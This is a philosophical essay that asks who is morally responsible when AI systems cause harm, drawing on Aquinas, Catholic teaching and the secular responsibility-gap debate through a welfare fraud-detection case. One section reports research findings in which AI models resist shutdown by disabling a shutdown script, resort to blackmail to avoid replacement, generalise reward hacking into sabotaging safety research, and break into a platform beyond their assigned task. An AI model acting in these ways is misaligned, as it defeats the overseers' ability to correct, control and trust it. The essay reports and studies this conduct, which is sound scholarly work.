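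For consequences that nobody foresaw, Aquinas separates those that usually follow from an act of that kind, which make the act worse, from those that follow "by accident and seldom", which do not. Whether an AI system's errors count as usual depends largely on which act one considers. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and that the errors are independent of one another. Each time the caseworker clicks "approve", she has a 99% chance of being right, so a wrongful decision is a rare result of a click. The director's decision to use the system covers all 300 recommendations a day. On average three of them will be wrong, and the chance of a day without any error is about 5% (0.99^300), so wrongful decisions are a usual result of the director's decision.

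The director can also be responsible without foreseeing which claimant will suffer or why the system will go wrong, just as a drunken driver is responsible without knowing whom he will hit. Wrongful accusation is an obvious danger of any system that looks for fraud, so an unusual cause is a weak excuse. This reasoning applies to much of the payroll example, provided the office took too few precautions against false accusations in general.

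But the reply cannot cover every case. Everyone who hires an employee or opens a road knows that something may go wrong. If this general awareness of risk were enough for blame, the Catechism's condition that harm be foreseeable would exclude almost nothing. Aquinas's archer presumably knew that people use roads, and his precautions still excused him. There are also kinds of harm that nobody had reason to consider. For example, burglars might learn to work out from the system's letters which claimants are in hospital.

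Even harm that the office foresaw may not be anyone's fault. If the office tested the system carefully, found that it made fewer mistakes than staff did, and gave claimants a quick way to appeal, it might have a proportionate reason to accept the remaining mistakes. An honest claimant who lost a week's income would still have been wronged, but it would be hard to say who had sinned.

The ox example also shows why learning systems need continuing attention. In the verse before the one Aquinas quotes, Exodus clears the owner of an ox that has never gored before. But a system that keeps adjusting itself can pass every inspection and develop a fault the next day, so its owner cannot rely on a clean record for long and has a duty to keep checking. This duty covers more carelessness, though some harm will still occur between reasonable checks.

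### Is AI still an instrument?

Catholics often say that AI is only a tool. Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, reports that Leo XIV has called it "above all else a tool" to counter exaggerated claims that it rivals human intelligence and agency. Scholastic philosophy, the medieval tradition that built on Aristotle, more exactly calls a tool an instrumental cause, which works by the power of its user, the principal cause.

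*Tools are for the worker* (Davison, 2024) applies this idea to machine learning. By definition, an instrument acts only because an agent moves it. In the Christ Church, Oxford interview *AI meets theology*, Davison says that instruments "don't act; we act with them". He adds that Aquinas did not belittle tools. It is truer to say that the sculptor carved the statue, but in a sense the chisel produced it too. An editorial in *Oikonomia* says that AI is at best a tool that assists human action under human direction, and warns that at worst it may obstruct human agency.

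Unlike a chisel, an AI agent can keep working for hours after its user has left. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025), a book by a research group that the Vatican convened, describes agents that receive a broad goal and pursue it with their own strategies. The group denies that this is true agency. It holds that a free choice is not random, and that people can own their choices only if they know what they are doing.

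Such a system can still be an instrument in Aquinas's sense. He held that when a thing moves towards an end without knowing the end, something else has directed it, as with an arrow in flight. An AI agent that searches for ways to reach a goal got both the goal and the ability to search from people. If it does not understand what it is doing, it is directed as the arrow is, though its search is more complicated than the arrow's flight. This supports the claim that the machine itself is not responsible.

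AI's status as an instrument does much less to show that a human is responsible. The careful archer was not guilty, even though the arrow was his instrument throughout. Using an instrument makes someone the principal cause of an effect, but the effect is imputable to that person only if it was also foreseeable and avoidable. This hardly matters with an ordinary tool, because users usually choose the means as well as the end, as a sculptor decides on every cut. Suppose, however, that the welfare director tells an AI agent to reduce overpayments by a tenth, and it does so by suspending the claims that take longest to check. The director wanted the reduction but never thought of the suspensions, so they are imputable to the director only if it was negligent to leave the choice of means so open.

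### The medieval comparison with God

David Danks and Mike Kirby, professors of philosophy and computing, offer a different model in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (2024), which the National Catholic Reporter republished. Medieval theologians had to explain how people designed by an all-knowing God could be responsible for their acts. Danks and Kirby say these theologians looked at what the intellect and the will each contributed. On a rainy day, for example, a man's intellect tells him to take an umbrella, and his will picks the red one over the blue. If his intellect left him only one possible action, he would not be responsible for it, and one might even conclude that God was. He is more responsible when his intellect leaves him more options.

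Danks and Kirby apply this to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The developers provide the taxi's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and how it can respond. If they wrote explicit rules for crossings, they are responsible for the accident. If someone painted the crossing unusually, or the taxi learned something the developers did not intend, its behaviour came mainly from its "will", and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby say they do not fully agree about what should follow from this.

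Danks and Kirby's comparison helps sort out what each party contributed, and it also covers managers and regulators, who restrict the system much as a king restricted his subjects. It is less convincing as an account of responsibility. Aquinas defines the will as the appetite of a rational being, so he would not attribute a will to a taxi merely because its code allowed several responses. Danks and Kirby themselves say it seems odd to judge a machine that had no choice. Aquinas also argues in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that the whole effect of an act comes from both God and the creature, in different ways, rather than a share from each.

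Aquinas's explanation of sin supports the opposite conclusion. He writes that God causes the movement in a sinful act but not what is wrong with it, just as a lame man's power to walk causes his walking but his crooked leg causes the limp. God is not to blame because the defect comes from the creature's free will. A developer cannot use this defence, because the developer also made the part of the system that causes the defect. If a taxi became more responsible as its developers' instructions became less complete, a company could reduce its own responsibility by leaving dangerous situations out of its plans.

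### Responsibility for how a tool is made

An instrument's own features also affect what people do with it. In the blog post *Aquinas on Whether Guns Kill People*, Stevenson accepts that a rifle cannot act or intend anything, but uses Aquinas to argue that this account is incomplete. According to the *Summa*, an axe makes a bench only because a carpenter uses it, but it cuts because it is sharp. Whoever sharpened it therefore contributed to every later use.

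This helps explain why Leo XIV can call AI a tool and still deny that it is morally neutral. In paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he asks people to examine a system's design and the view of human beings and society built into its data and models, as well as whether they use it for good or bad purposes. In paragraph 111, he compares developers to writers and artists, who must consider the values their works convey. He says that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity, so developers bear "a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility".

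This moves part of the question of imputability back to when people made the system. The fraud system, for example, might score each claim and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also accuses more honest people. Whoever sets it accepts some false accusations in exchange for detecting some fraud. That person can't plead that the accusations were unforeseeable, though there may have been a good reason to accept them. Someone also decided to treat steady wages as normal, and that decision was unfair to shift workers before the system flagged any of them.

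The argument has a limit because, as Leo XIV acknowledges, developers do not design every detail of a modern system. A model may learn from old case files to treat irregular pay as a warning sign, without anyone having chosen that rule. The developers are then responsible for their choice of files and for how well they checked the result, but they did not will the rule. Here too, they are to blame for it only if they could and should have found it. Bad design also does not excuse the people who use the system, since paragraph 104 covers systems "designed or used" in a way that treats some lives as less worthy.

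### Helping others to do wrong

Several people usually contribute to a harmful decision. The Catechism teaches that people share responsibility for others' sins if they take part directly and voluntarily, or if they order, advise, praise or approve them (paragraph 1868). They also share responsibility if they protect wrongdoers, or if they have a duty to disclose or hinder a sin and fail to do so.

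Theologians distinguish two kinds of cooperation in wrongdoing. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing that intention, can be acceptable if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and the reason for it is serious enough, given how grave the wrong is and how closely the help is connected to it. A vendor who tunes the system in order to help an office drive honest claimants away cooperates formally. A technician who keeps the same office's servers running, and needs the job, probably cooperates only materially and at some distance.

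These rules extend responsibility from one guilty person to others, so they apply only when a person has done wrong. Because software cannot sin, nobody can be an accomplice to it. If the developer, the vendor and the director all acted reasonably, the caseworker had no wrong to cooperate in, even though her click stopped an honest man's benefit.

In his teaching on social sin in *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984), John Paul II insists that sin is always the act of an individual person, and that people must not blame their sins on "structures, systems or other people". When the Church condemns a social evil, it is condemning the accumulated effect of many personal sins. These include the sins of people who cause or exploit the evil, of people who could have limited it but did not, out of laziness, fear, indifference or a "conspiracy of silence", and of people who excuse themselves by saying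 that the world cannot be changed. He also warns against weakening the idea of sin until it exists "but no one knows who commits it".

This aptly describes an office where everyone knows that the checks are empty and nobody mentions it. It does not prove that someone is guilty whenever a system does harm, because one must first show that the harm came from sins rather than honest mistakes. Grisez holds that every social sin originates in people's wrong choices, but that some of these choices are only "materially" sinful, meaning that the choice is wrong but the person who made it is not guilty. John Paul II also concedes that the causes of large-scale evils are complex and "not always identifiable".

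He also writes that an institution or structure does not perform moral acts and so "cannot in itself be good or bad", which seems to contradict Leo XIV's view that AI is not neutral. The two views are compatible if a system is bad only because of the people who made it, as an unjust law is bad although only the legislators can sin. The Catechism treats "structures of sin" this way in paragraph 1869, which calls them the expression and effect of personal sins and says that they lead their victims to do evil in turn. A fraud-detection system built on contempt for the poor could lead a caseworker who began with no such contempt to do wrong.

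### The four people in the welfare case

The developer did not intend to harm the shift worker. But many people who claim benefits have irregular hours, so anyone who builds a fraud detection system for a welfare office ought to test how it treats them. If the developer never ran that test, this looks like Aquinas's ignorance of something one should have known, and the harm is imputable. If the developer ran it and found no problem, and the system only later began to treat irregular pay as a sign of fraud, the developer resembles the careful archer. The remaining question would be whether it was reasonable to let the system keep adjusting itself in an office where a mistake can cost people their income.

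The vendor maintains the system, so it is still in charge of it after delivery. If the contract required the vendor's staff to watch for changes like the later one, they can hardly say it was out of their control. If other offices had already complained about how the system handled shift workers, the vendor had been warned, like the man with the dangerous ox. But if the welfare office refused to share its results, the vendor's staff may have been unable to prevent the harm.

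The director chose both the system and the workload, and 96 seconds is too little time to check a complicated claim. Wrongful decisions were therefore foreseeable, and the director could have reduced them by hiring more staff or approving fewer recommendations. Saving money is a legitimate aim for a public office, but it is a weak reason for taking away income that people depend on. If the director also avoided counting successful appeals so as not to have to act on the number, that would be affected ignorance.

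The caseworker stopped the payment, but she had the least power to prevent the error. If she could not investigate any claim properly in the time she had, she is not responsible for failing to discover that the worker was honest. Under paragraph 1735 of the Catechism, habit, inadvertence, fear and duress can also reduce or remove responsibility. Aquinas is stricter about fear. He writes that a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, although he would never do so in calm weather. If the caseworker suspected that the recommendation was wrong and approved it to keep her job, she also acted voluntarily, though her fear may lessen the blame. She would also be cooperating materially in the director's negligence, and she may have had a duty to tell someone that the checks had become a formality.

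On these facts, the director is the most likely to be at fault, followed by the developer if nobody tested the system on irregular pay. The shift worker would still have lost his benefit, but there might be no one to blame, if the developer had tested for irregular pay, the vendor had checked the system that week, and the caseworker had had an hour to review the file and found the same misleading records as the software did.

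## The responsibility gap

Secular philosophers have argued for two decades about this kind of harm, for which no one seems to be to blame. The debate began in 2004, when Andreas Matthias published *The responsibility gap* while working in a university computing centre in Germany. The Irish Times (2023) reports that the Galway lecturer John Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal". Later writers on AI and responsibility usually start from it, even if they disagree with it.

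### Matthias's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, and their makers and users can neither predict nor control some of what they do.
3. So no one is responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. The owner is responsible if it burns down the house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion. An operating manual gives buyers control by telling them what a device will do, so they can answer for using it. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls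 into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, so any error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, and its makers have to allow those mistakes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery.

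Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give such machines up, so the gap will widen.

The argument depends heavily on what people must know to be responsible. Lift makers can estimate how often their lifts will perform badly, but Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee against errors. They don't, but blame doesn't require a guarantee. If it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, as Catholic moral theology holds, makers and users are responsible for more than Matthias allows. He partly concedes this in another footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings.

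Another of Matthias's examples involves foreseen harm rather than ignorance. A program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that lack an experienced pathologist, and its makers have tuned it to raise false alarms rather than miss a tumour. Everyone knows that some healthy patients will receive a frightening diagnosis. If nobody is to blame for that, it is because the risk was worth taking, which is the Catholic test of a proportionate reason.

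With these corrections the argument still works, but it covers fewer cases. It applies to harm of a kind nobody could reasonably have foreseen, as when the burglars learn from the welfare office's letters which claimants are in hospital, and to harm from errors that reasonable precautions did not catch.

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility could disappear inside large organisations long before machines could learn. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a partly automated car. Its driver relies on a carmaker, which relies on one company for digital systems and another for machine learning. The machine learning uses data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, manage the traffic and license the drivers. A crash may result from small contributions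 by all of them.

The problem of many hands differs from the one Matthias describes. With many hands, somebody usually knew each important fact, but no one knew enough of them. An investigator can often put the facts together afterwards and find that several people were careless. When a machine has learned something unexpected, there may be no such facts to put together, because nobody knew what it would learn.

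The original welfare case is mostly a problem of many hands. The director knew about the 96 seconds, the developer knew whether anyone had tested the system on irregular pay, and the caseworker knew that her checks were meaningless. The version with the payroll software is closer to Matthias's problem. In that version, the developer and the vendor had taken reasonable care, but months after delivery the system learned to flag people whose employers had changed payroll software.

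Better records and clearer job descriptions can do a lot about many hands. They cannot supply knowledge that nobody had.

### Four gaps, and a fifth

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps. They also argue that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without any AI, so learning machines did not create the problem. All four gaps can appear in the payroll version of the welfare case.

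The gap Matthias describes is the **culpability gap**, in which people do harm but each has a legitimate excuse. For example, a claimant loses her income after her employer adopts new payroll software, and neither the developer nor the vendor could reasonably have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

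The **moral accountability gap** concerns the ordinary questions people ask one another about their reasons for acting, often without meaning to blame anyone. When the claimant asks why the office suspected her, the caseworker can only say that the system flagged the claim, because neither the caseworker nor the developer can see how it reached that result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the similar example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI diagnosis to a patient.

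The **public accountability gap** arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to the public bodies entitled to question them. This happens partly because much of the wide discretion caseworkers once had has passed to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. Private contractors, who often do this work, may refuse to disclose how their products work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. If a member of parliament asks the welfare director about the payroll error, the director may have to ask the vendor, who may refuse to answer on grounds of trade secrecy.

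The **active responsibility gap** can exist before anything goes wrong. It arises when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. The vendor's engineers might monitor the system's overall accuracy as it learns and consider their work done. If nobody is responsible for checking what happens to people the system wrongly flags, the next error will also go unnoticed for longer than it should.

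Danaher (2016) adds a **retribution gap**. When people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, more victims will find nobody to punish, because robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for blame. The claimant might get her money back and still want someone punished. There is a risk that she, or the newspapers, will blame the caseworker whose name is on the letter. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) similarly warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless the organisation sets out who is accountable for what.

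### Philosophers who deny that there is a gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist, and others agree that they exist but see little cause for concern. The rest are worried, though some of them think people can fill the gaps.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, belongs to the first group and regards responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms, including giving reasons and putting things right for the future. On this view the first premise is too narrow, because people can be responsible in some of these ways without having foreseen or controlled the harm. Tigard is right that the vendor can owe the claimant an explanation and a corrected system even if it did nothing wrong. But this does not make the vendor blameworthy, so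 it answers Matthias only by changing which kind of responsibility is in question and leaves the culpability gap open.

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) argues against the second premise. The paper is part of a debate about autonomous weapons that Robert Sparrow began in 2007, but its reasoning applies more generally. Himmelreich argues that commanders can control whether a weapon does unwarranted harm, and can be responsible because they are in command. The welfare director is in a similar position, since the director decides whether the system runs. The argument succeeds where the harm was a known danger of running the system. It is much less convincing for the burglars, because being able to switch a system off is only useful to someone who has a reason to do so.

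In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp instead reject the conclusion that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that no blame is missing when a harm is blameless, and that otherwise the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who could have made the machine safer. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

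This is the most successful argument against a responsibility gap, and it is close to Catholic moral theology. Nobody thinks the careful archer's lack of guilt leaves a gap. The argument is a good objection to the word "gap", at least for blame. But it accepts that some harms are nobody's fault, so it does not support the claim that some human is always responsible.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges people who worry about such gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and to explain why it would be bad. The first challenge is a fair criticism of Matthias, whose examples combine unforeseeable harms with foreseeable ones that were worth risking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's warnings about careless designers and uncompensated victims offer an answer to the second. A defender of Königs could reply that safety rules and compensation funds would deal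 with both problems without anyone having to be at fault. This reply is more convincing about compensation than about explanations, which a fund does not provide.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. People accept this, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if its makers reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person and kept failures as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, but people disagree about what it involves for learning systems. The objection should lose force as standards develop, but it is a good one for now, because it is hard to say that the welfare office took every reasonable precaution if no one has settled what those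 are.

Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, and a machine could spare people the burden of making them. Deciding who gets a ventilator when a hospital has too few might be an example. A welfare office doesn't face a tragic choice between honest claimants, because it could check their claims properly.

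### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and ask whether anyone could fairly divide responsibility for the result among its individual members. They require four things of a fair division:

1. A member has a share only if its actions affected the outcome (attributability).
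2. No member's share is greater than the probability with which it could have predicted that type of outcome (the foreseeability bound).
3. At least one member has a share that is more than negligible (non-vacuity).
4. The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over (completeness).

The theorem applies to groups that contain a loop, where people's actions affect AI agents whose actions affect those people. Each agent in the loop gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how far the agent acts outside what humans would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can predict its joint results with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). When Λ is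 greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is below 1 and no fair division exists.

In an example of automated trading, the smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.621. Their shares of responsibility can then total at most 3 × (1 − 0.621), or about 1.14, which is just over the 1 needed to cover all of it. If the agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous. Once people and sufficiently independent machines keep reacting to each other, nobody in the group can foresee enough of the result to answer for all of it.

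The welfare office has such a loop if the fraud system learns from the caseworker's clicks. The system flags a claim, the caseworker approves the flag, and the system treats her approval as confirmation and flags more claims like it. With two members in the loop, the threshold for Λ is 0.5. If Λ were 0.6, each member could have at most 0.4 of the responsibility, so at least 0.2 would be left over.

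But one of those two members is the software, and the Vatican, unlike Tibebu and Shemtaga, does not let AI agents hold shares of responsibility. If the caseworker is the only one in the loop who can be responsible, six-tenths of the responsibility is left over. Even a Λ of 0.1, far below the threshold, would leave a tenth with nobody. If the four requirements were correct, denying that machines are responsible would make the gap larger.

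There are good reasons to reject these requirements. If someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, the probability of a shot is one in six. Under the second requirement, the shooter could then have at most a sixth of the responsibility for the death, which hardly anyone would accept. The fourth requirement is doubtful too, because moral responsibility is not a fixed quantity. Two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention the legal rule that makes each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, which is hard to reconcile with shares that must add up to 1.

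The theorem also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, and such outcomes are rare in practice. The welfare director and the developer are outside the loop, but both affect what it does, because the director set the workload and the developer decided that the system should learn from clicks. They are also the people most likely to be at fault.

The proof's main bound, 1 − Λ, also leaves out how common a type of outcome is, which partly determines how well people can predict it. One of the proofs in the appendix includes this factor. The welfare director can predict that almost every day will bring a wrongful decision, however independent the software is, so the bound can fail for the sort of harm that is easiest to foresee.

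Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 computer-generated groups, and it held every time. They say this only confirms that the model is consistent with itself, and they leave estimating the autonomy of real systems to future work. So the theorem does not establish that responsibility gaps exist in real offices or hospitals. It does suggest a sensible design, in which people review an AI system's output but the system does not adapt to its reviewers in the same round of decisions.

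### Whether AI pursues only the goals people give it

The Vatican mostly agrees with Matthias on the facts. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can reach solutions its programmers did not foresee, and says that this raises fundamental questions about responsibility (paragraph 3). It concedes that responsibility becomes hard to assign (paragraph 44) and adds a version of the many-hands problem, since no single person can oversee all the data these systems use (paragraph 53). It answers that ultimate responsibility should rest with human decision-makers. This demand does not refute Matthias, who could agree with it and still ask how anyone is to meet it.

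The claim in paragraph 45 that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them" is the closest thing to a proof that responsibility stays with humans. If it were true, a person would have set every goal an AI system pursues, but published experiments give reason to doubt it.

Some evidence fits the Vatican's claim quite well. In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to solve a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nobody had asked them to disable it, but doing so helped them finish the task. Matthias had imagined a similar case, in which a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. In both cases, people chose the goal and the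 machine found a means they would have forbidden.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let some learn they would soon be replaced. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. Some did so even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, so the assigned goal gave them no reason to resist. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, but the experiment only had to show that such behaviour was possible.

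Later that year, Anthropic's paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious requests, though no one had trained it to do either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though no one had assigned them to do so.

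The Vatican's sentence in paragraph 45 is accurate for the fraud system, which has one narrow task, but too strong for the most capable AI agents. A defender can stress the word "ultimately", since everything a system does goes back to people's choices of training methods, data and rewards. But people can cause a system's behavior without assigning all its aims, just as parents cause a child to exist and shape its character without assigning every aim it later has.

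Even where the claim is accurate, it does not show that somebody can answer for the result. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. After its owner dies, the agent keeps running for years and then causes harm. It is still pursuing a goal its owner gave it, but the owner is no longer alive to answer for the harm.

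### What the Vatican's demand could achieve

Meeting the Vatican's demand could largely close the public accountability gap. A government can refuse to buy any system if the vendor won't explain the system's failures to parliament, and it can name an official whom claimants can question. The obstacles are mainly political. In the same Irish Times interview, Matthias says that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

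The demand could also narrow the active responsibility gap, especially when read with paragraph 47, where the Vatican extends responsibility to include caring for others. Engineers are already working on ways to assign such duties before a system goes into use. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose checking for mismatches between how a system behaves and what each person around it is supposed to do, then writing down the oversight each mismatch requires. In a trial against a standard method, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students, though, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real industrial project. The vendor's engineers could also read in such a document that wrongly flagged claimants are their concern and still not care about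 them.

The moral accountability gap would remain partly open even if the caseworker had more time and better information. She could then tell a claimant what data the system uses, what she checked herself and how to appeal. But if nobody can reconstruct how the network reached its result, she still could not say why it selected this claim.

The demand would reduce the culpability gap by creating duties that people can fail to perform. If the welfare office had to compare its flags by employer every week, anyone who skipped the comparison would be at fault for any error the comparison would have revealed. But the system might start flagging the new payroll software the day after a careful check, and the first claimants to lose their benefits would have nobody to blame.

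The demand leaves the retribution gap open and might encourage scapegoating. An office that wanted to give the claimants a culprit could quote paragraph 44, point out that the caseworker was the human decision-maker, and dismiss her, even though she could not have known about the error.

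## Answering for harm without being at fault

An office that quotes paragraph 44 to dismiss a blameless caseworker assumes that "ultimate responsibility" means blame. In the payroll version of the welfare case, everyone took reasonable care, so on that assumption the Vatican's demand applies to nobody. If anyone is ultimately responsible there, they must be responsible in a sense that doesn't require fault.

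### Two readings of "ultimate responsibility"

The Vatican's claim that some human is always responsible can be read as a description or as a demand, and paragraph 44 gives some support to both readings. The two offices first say that "determining who is responsible becomes difficult", which suggests that someone is already responsible and has yet to be identified. Their remedy, however, is an arrangement that people have to put in place, which fits a demand better.

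If responsibility means blame, the description is false in the payroll case. The demand still holds as a rule that someone must answer for the harm. A ministry can require the director to answer claimants' letters, explain the harm, repair it and try to prevent the next one, but it can't make the director guilty of an error that no reasonable check would have found. Philosophers use "answerability" for the duty to give reasons for an outcome to the people it affects, whether or not one is to blame.

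Secular writers defend a similar rule. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) write that responsibility for acting on a machine's outputs "must always rest with a human being", but they also warn against holding people responsible for things they could not control. Tibebu and Shemtaga present a theorem that responsibility cannot always be divided fairly among individuals, but they still propose that groups should answer jointly when it cannot. This is consistent with their theorem because a rule about who must answer for harm does not depend on finding someone who was already to blame.

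It does need a justification, though. Otherwise, making a blameless person answer would be a polite fiction.

### Agent-regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) quotes Williams's remark that "there is something special about his relation to this happening", which the driver's innocence does not remove. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. A bystander can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, and he will probably want to do something for the family. Most people would think badly of a driver who gave the matter no further thought once he had established his innocence.

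On this account, a person whose action caused harm owes regret and a willingness to make amends, even if they were not at fault. A blameless driver in a fatal accident, for example, can offer both without pretence, because the driver did cause the death.

The caseworker who clicked "approve" is in much the same position. But agent-regret is a poor guide to who in an organisation should answer, since it comes most naturally to the person nearest the harm, while the engineer who let the system keep adjusting itself may never hear about the claimant. The caseworker's regret, however sincere, also doesn't restore the claimant's income.

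### Taking responsibility

In a book about what he calls the "Lorry Driver Paradox", Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility could be a "normative power", meaning an ability to change one's duties by declaring that one is doing so. Promising is a familiar example of such a power, since a man who promises to help a friend move house takes on a duty he did not have before.

In the same way, the director could tell the claimant, "I will answer for this." The director would then owe her an explanation, an apology and a check on whether other people had lost their benefits for the same reason. The declaration would bind the director, so ignoring her next letter would be a fresh wrong, much like breaking a promise. Only people who helped to build or use the system can make this declaration, because it would mean little from a stranger. Making it does not transfer blame to them, because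 blame requires fault and volunteering to answer for a harm does not put anyone at fault.

Paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et Nova* hints at this idea. The Vatican writes there that people who use AI and follow its results "create a context" in which they are ultimately responsible. On that wording, people take on responsibility when they choose to delegate.

If taking responsibility is voluntary, a director who does not want to answer for harm can stay silent. A ministry could fix this weakness by making the duty to answer a condition of the job. That is close to the rule in paragraph 44, though taking responsibility would then be less voluntary than making a promise.

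### Vicarious responsibility

Goetze looks for a duty to answer for harm that exists whether or not anyone offers to take it on. Suppose a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up, although they did not pour the gravy. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would have misunderstood something about being parents. The parents have vicarious responsibility, which means that they answer for what someone else did.

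Goetze explains the duty to answer for harm without being at fault by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Software developers are entangled with a learning system because they chose its training data, set its goals and decided when it was ready. When it does harm, they owe the victims an apology, an account of what happened and help in putting it right, and they should change the system or even stop supplying it. Goetze answers the charge of pretence by saying that people already live by such duties and didn't invent them to solve a puzzle about AI.

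The account is more convincing about why developers owe something than about how much they owe. According to Goetze, the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. That works well for parents, but it implies that an engineer whose identity centers on the job owes the claimant more than a colleague who does it for the salary, even if they built the system together. It seems better to measure the duty by what each of them could have done about the system. Goetze partly relies on this measure too, when arguing that computing professionals are best placed to anticipate and correct harm.

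### Answerability that comes with a role

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, base the duty to answer for harm on a person's role. In their example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Over time, the agent declines so many meetings that it cuts a student off from supervision. She may not have foreseen this, but supervising students is part of her role, and she had chances to guard against neglecting them when she wrote and revised the agent's instructions. She therefore owes the student an answer, even if her instructions were as good as anyone could expect.

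Baum and colleagues call a person's duty to answer for harm "strict moral answerability", because it doesn't depend on fault. Her answer might be a justification, which shows that the agent did nothing wrong, or an excuse, which admits that something went wrong but denies that she was to blame. The question of blame arises only if she can offer neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgment. If the researcher judged everything well, she has no policy to revise and nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that a person can respond to the reasons against a harm either by stopping it as it happens or by taking precautions against harm of that type. The researcher had only the second opportunity.

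How much this covers depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. Wrongly stopping someone's benefit is clearly a harm that a welfare director must guard against, so the payroll error qualifies. Burglaries that exploit the office's letters qualify only under a broad heading such as "misuse of claimants' information". It would be unfair to blame the director on the basis of such a broad heading, but using it here is easier to accept because the director at first owes only an honest reply.

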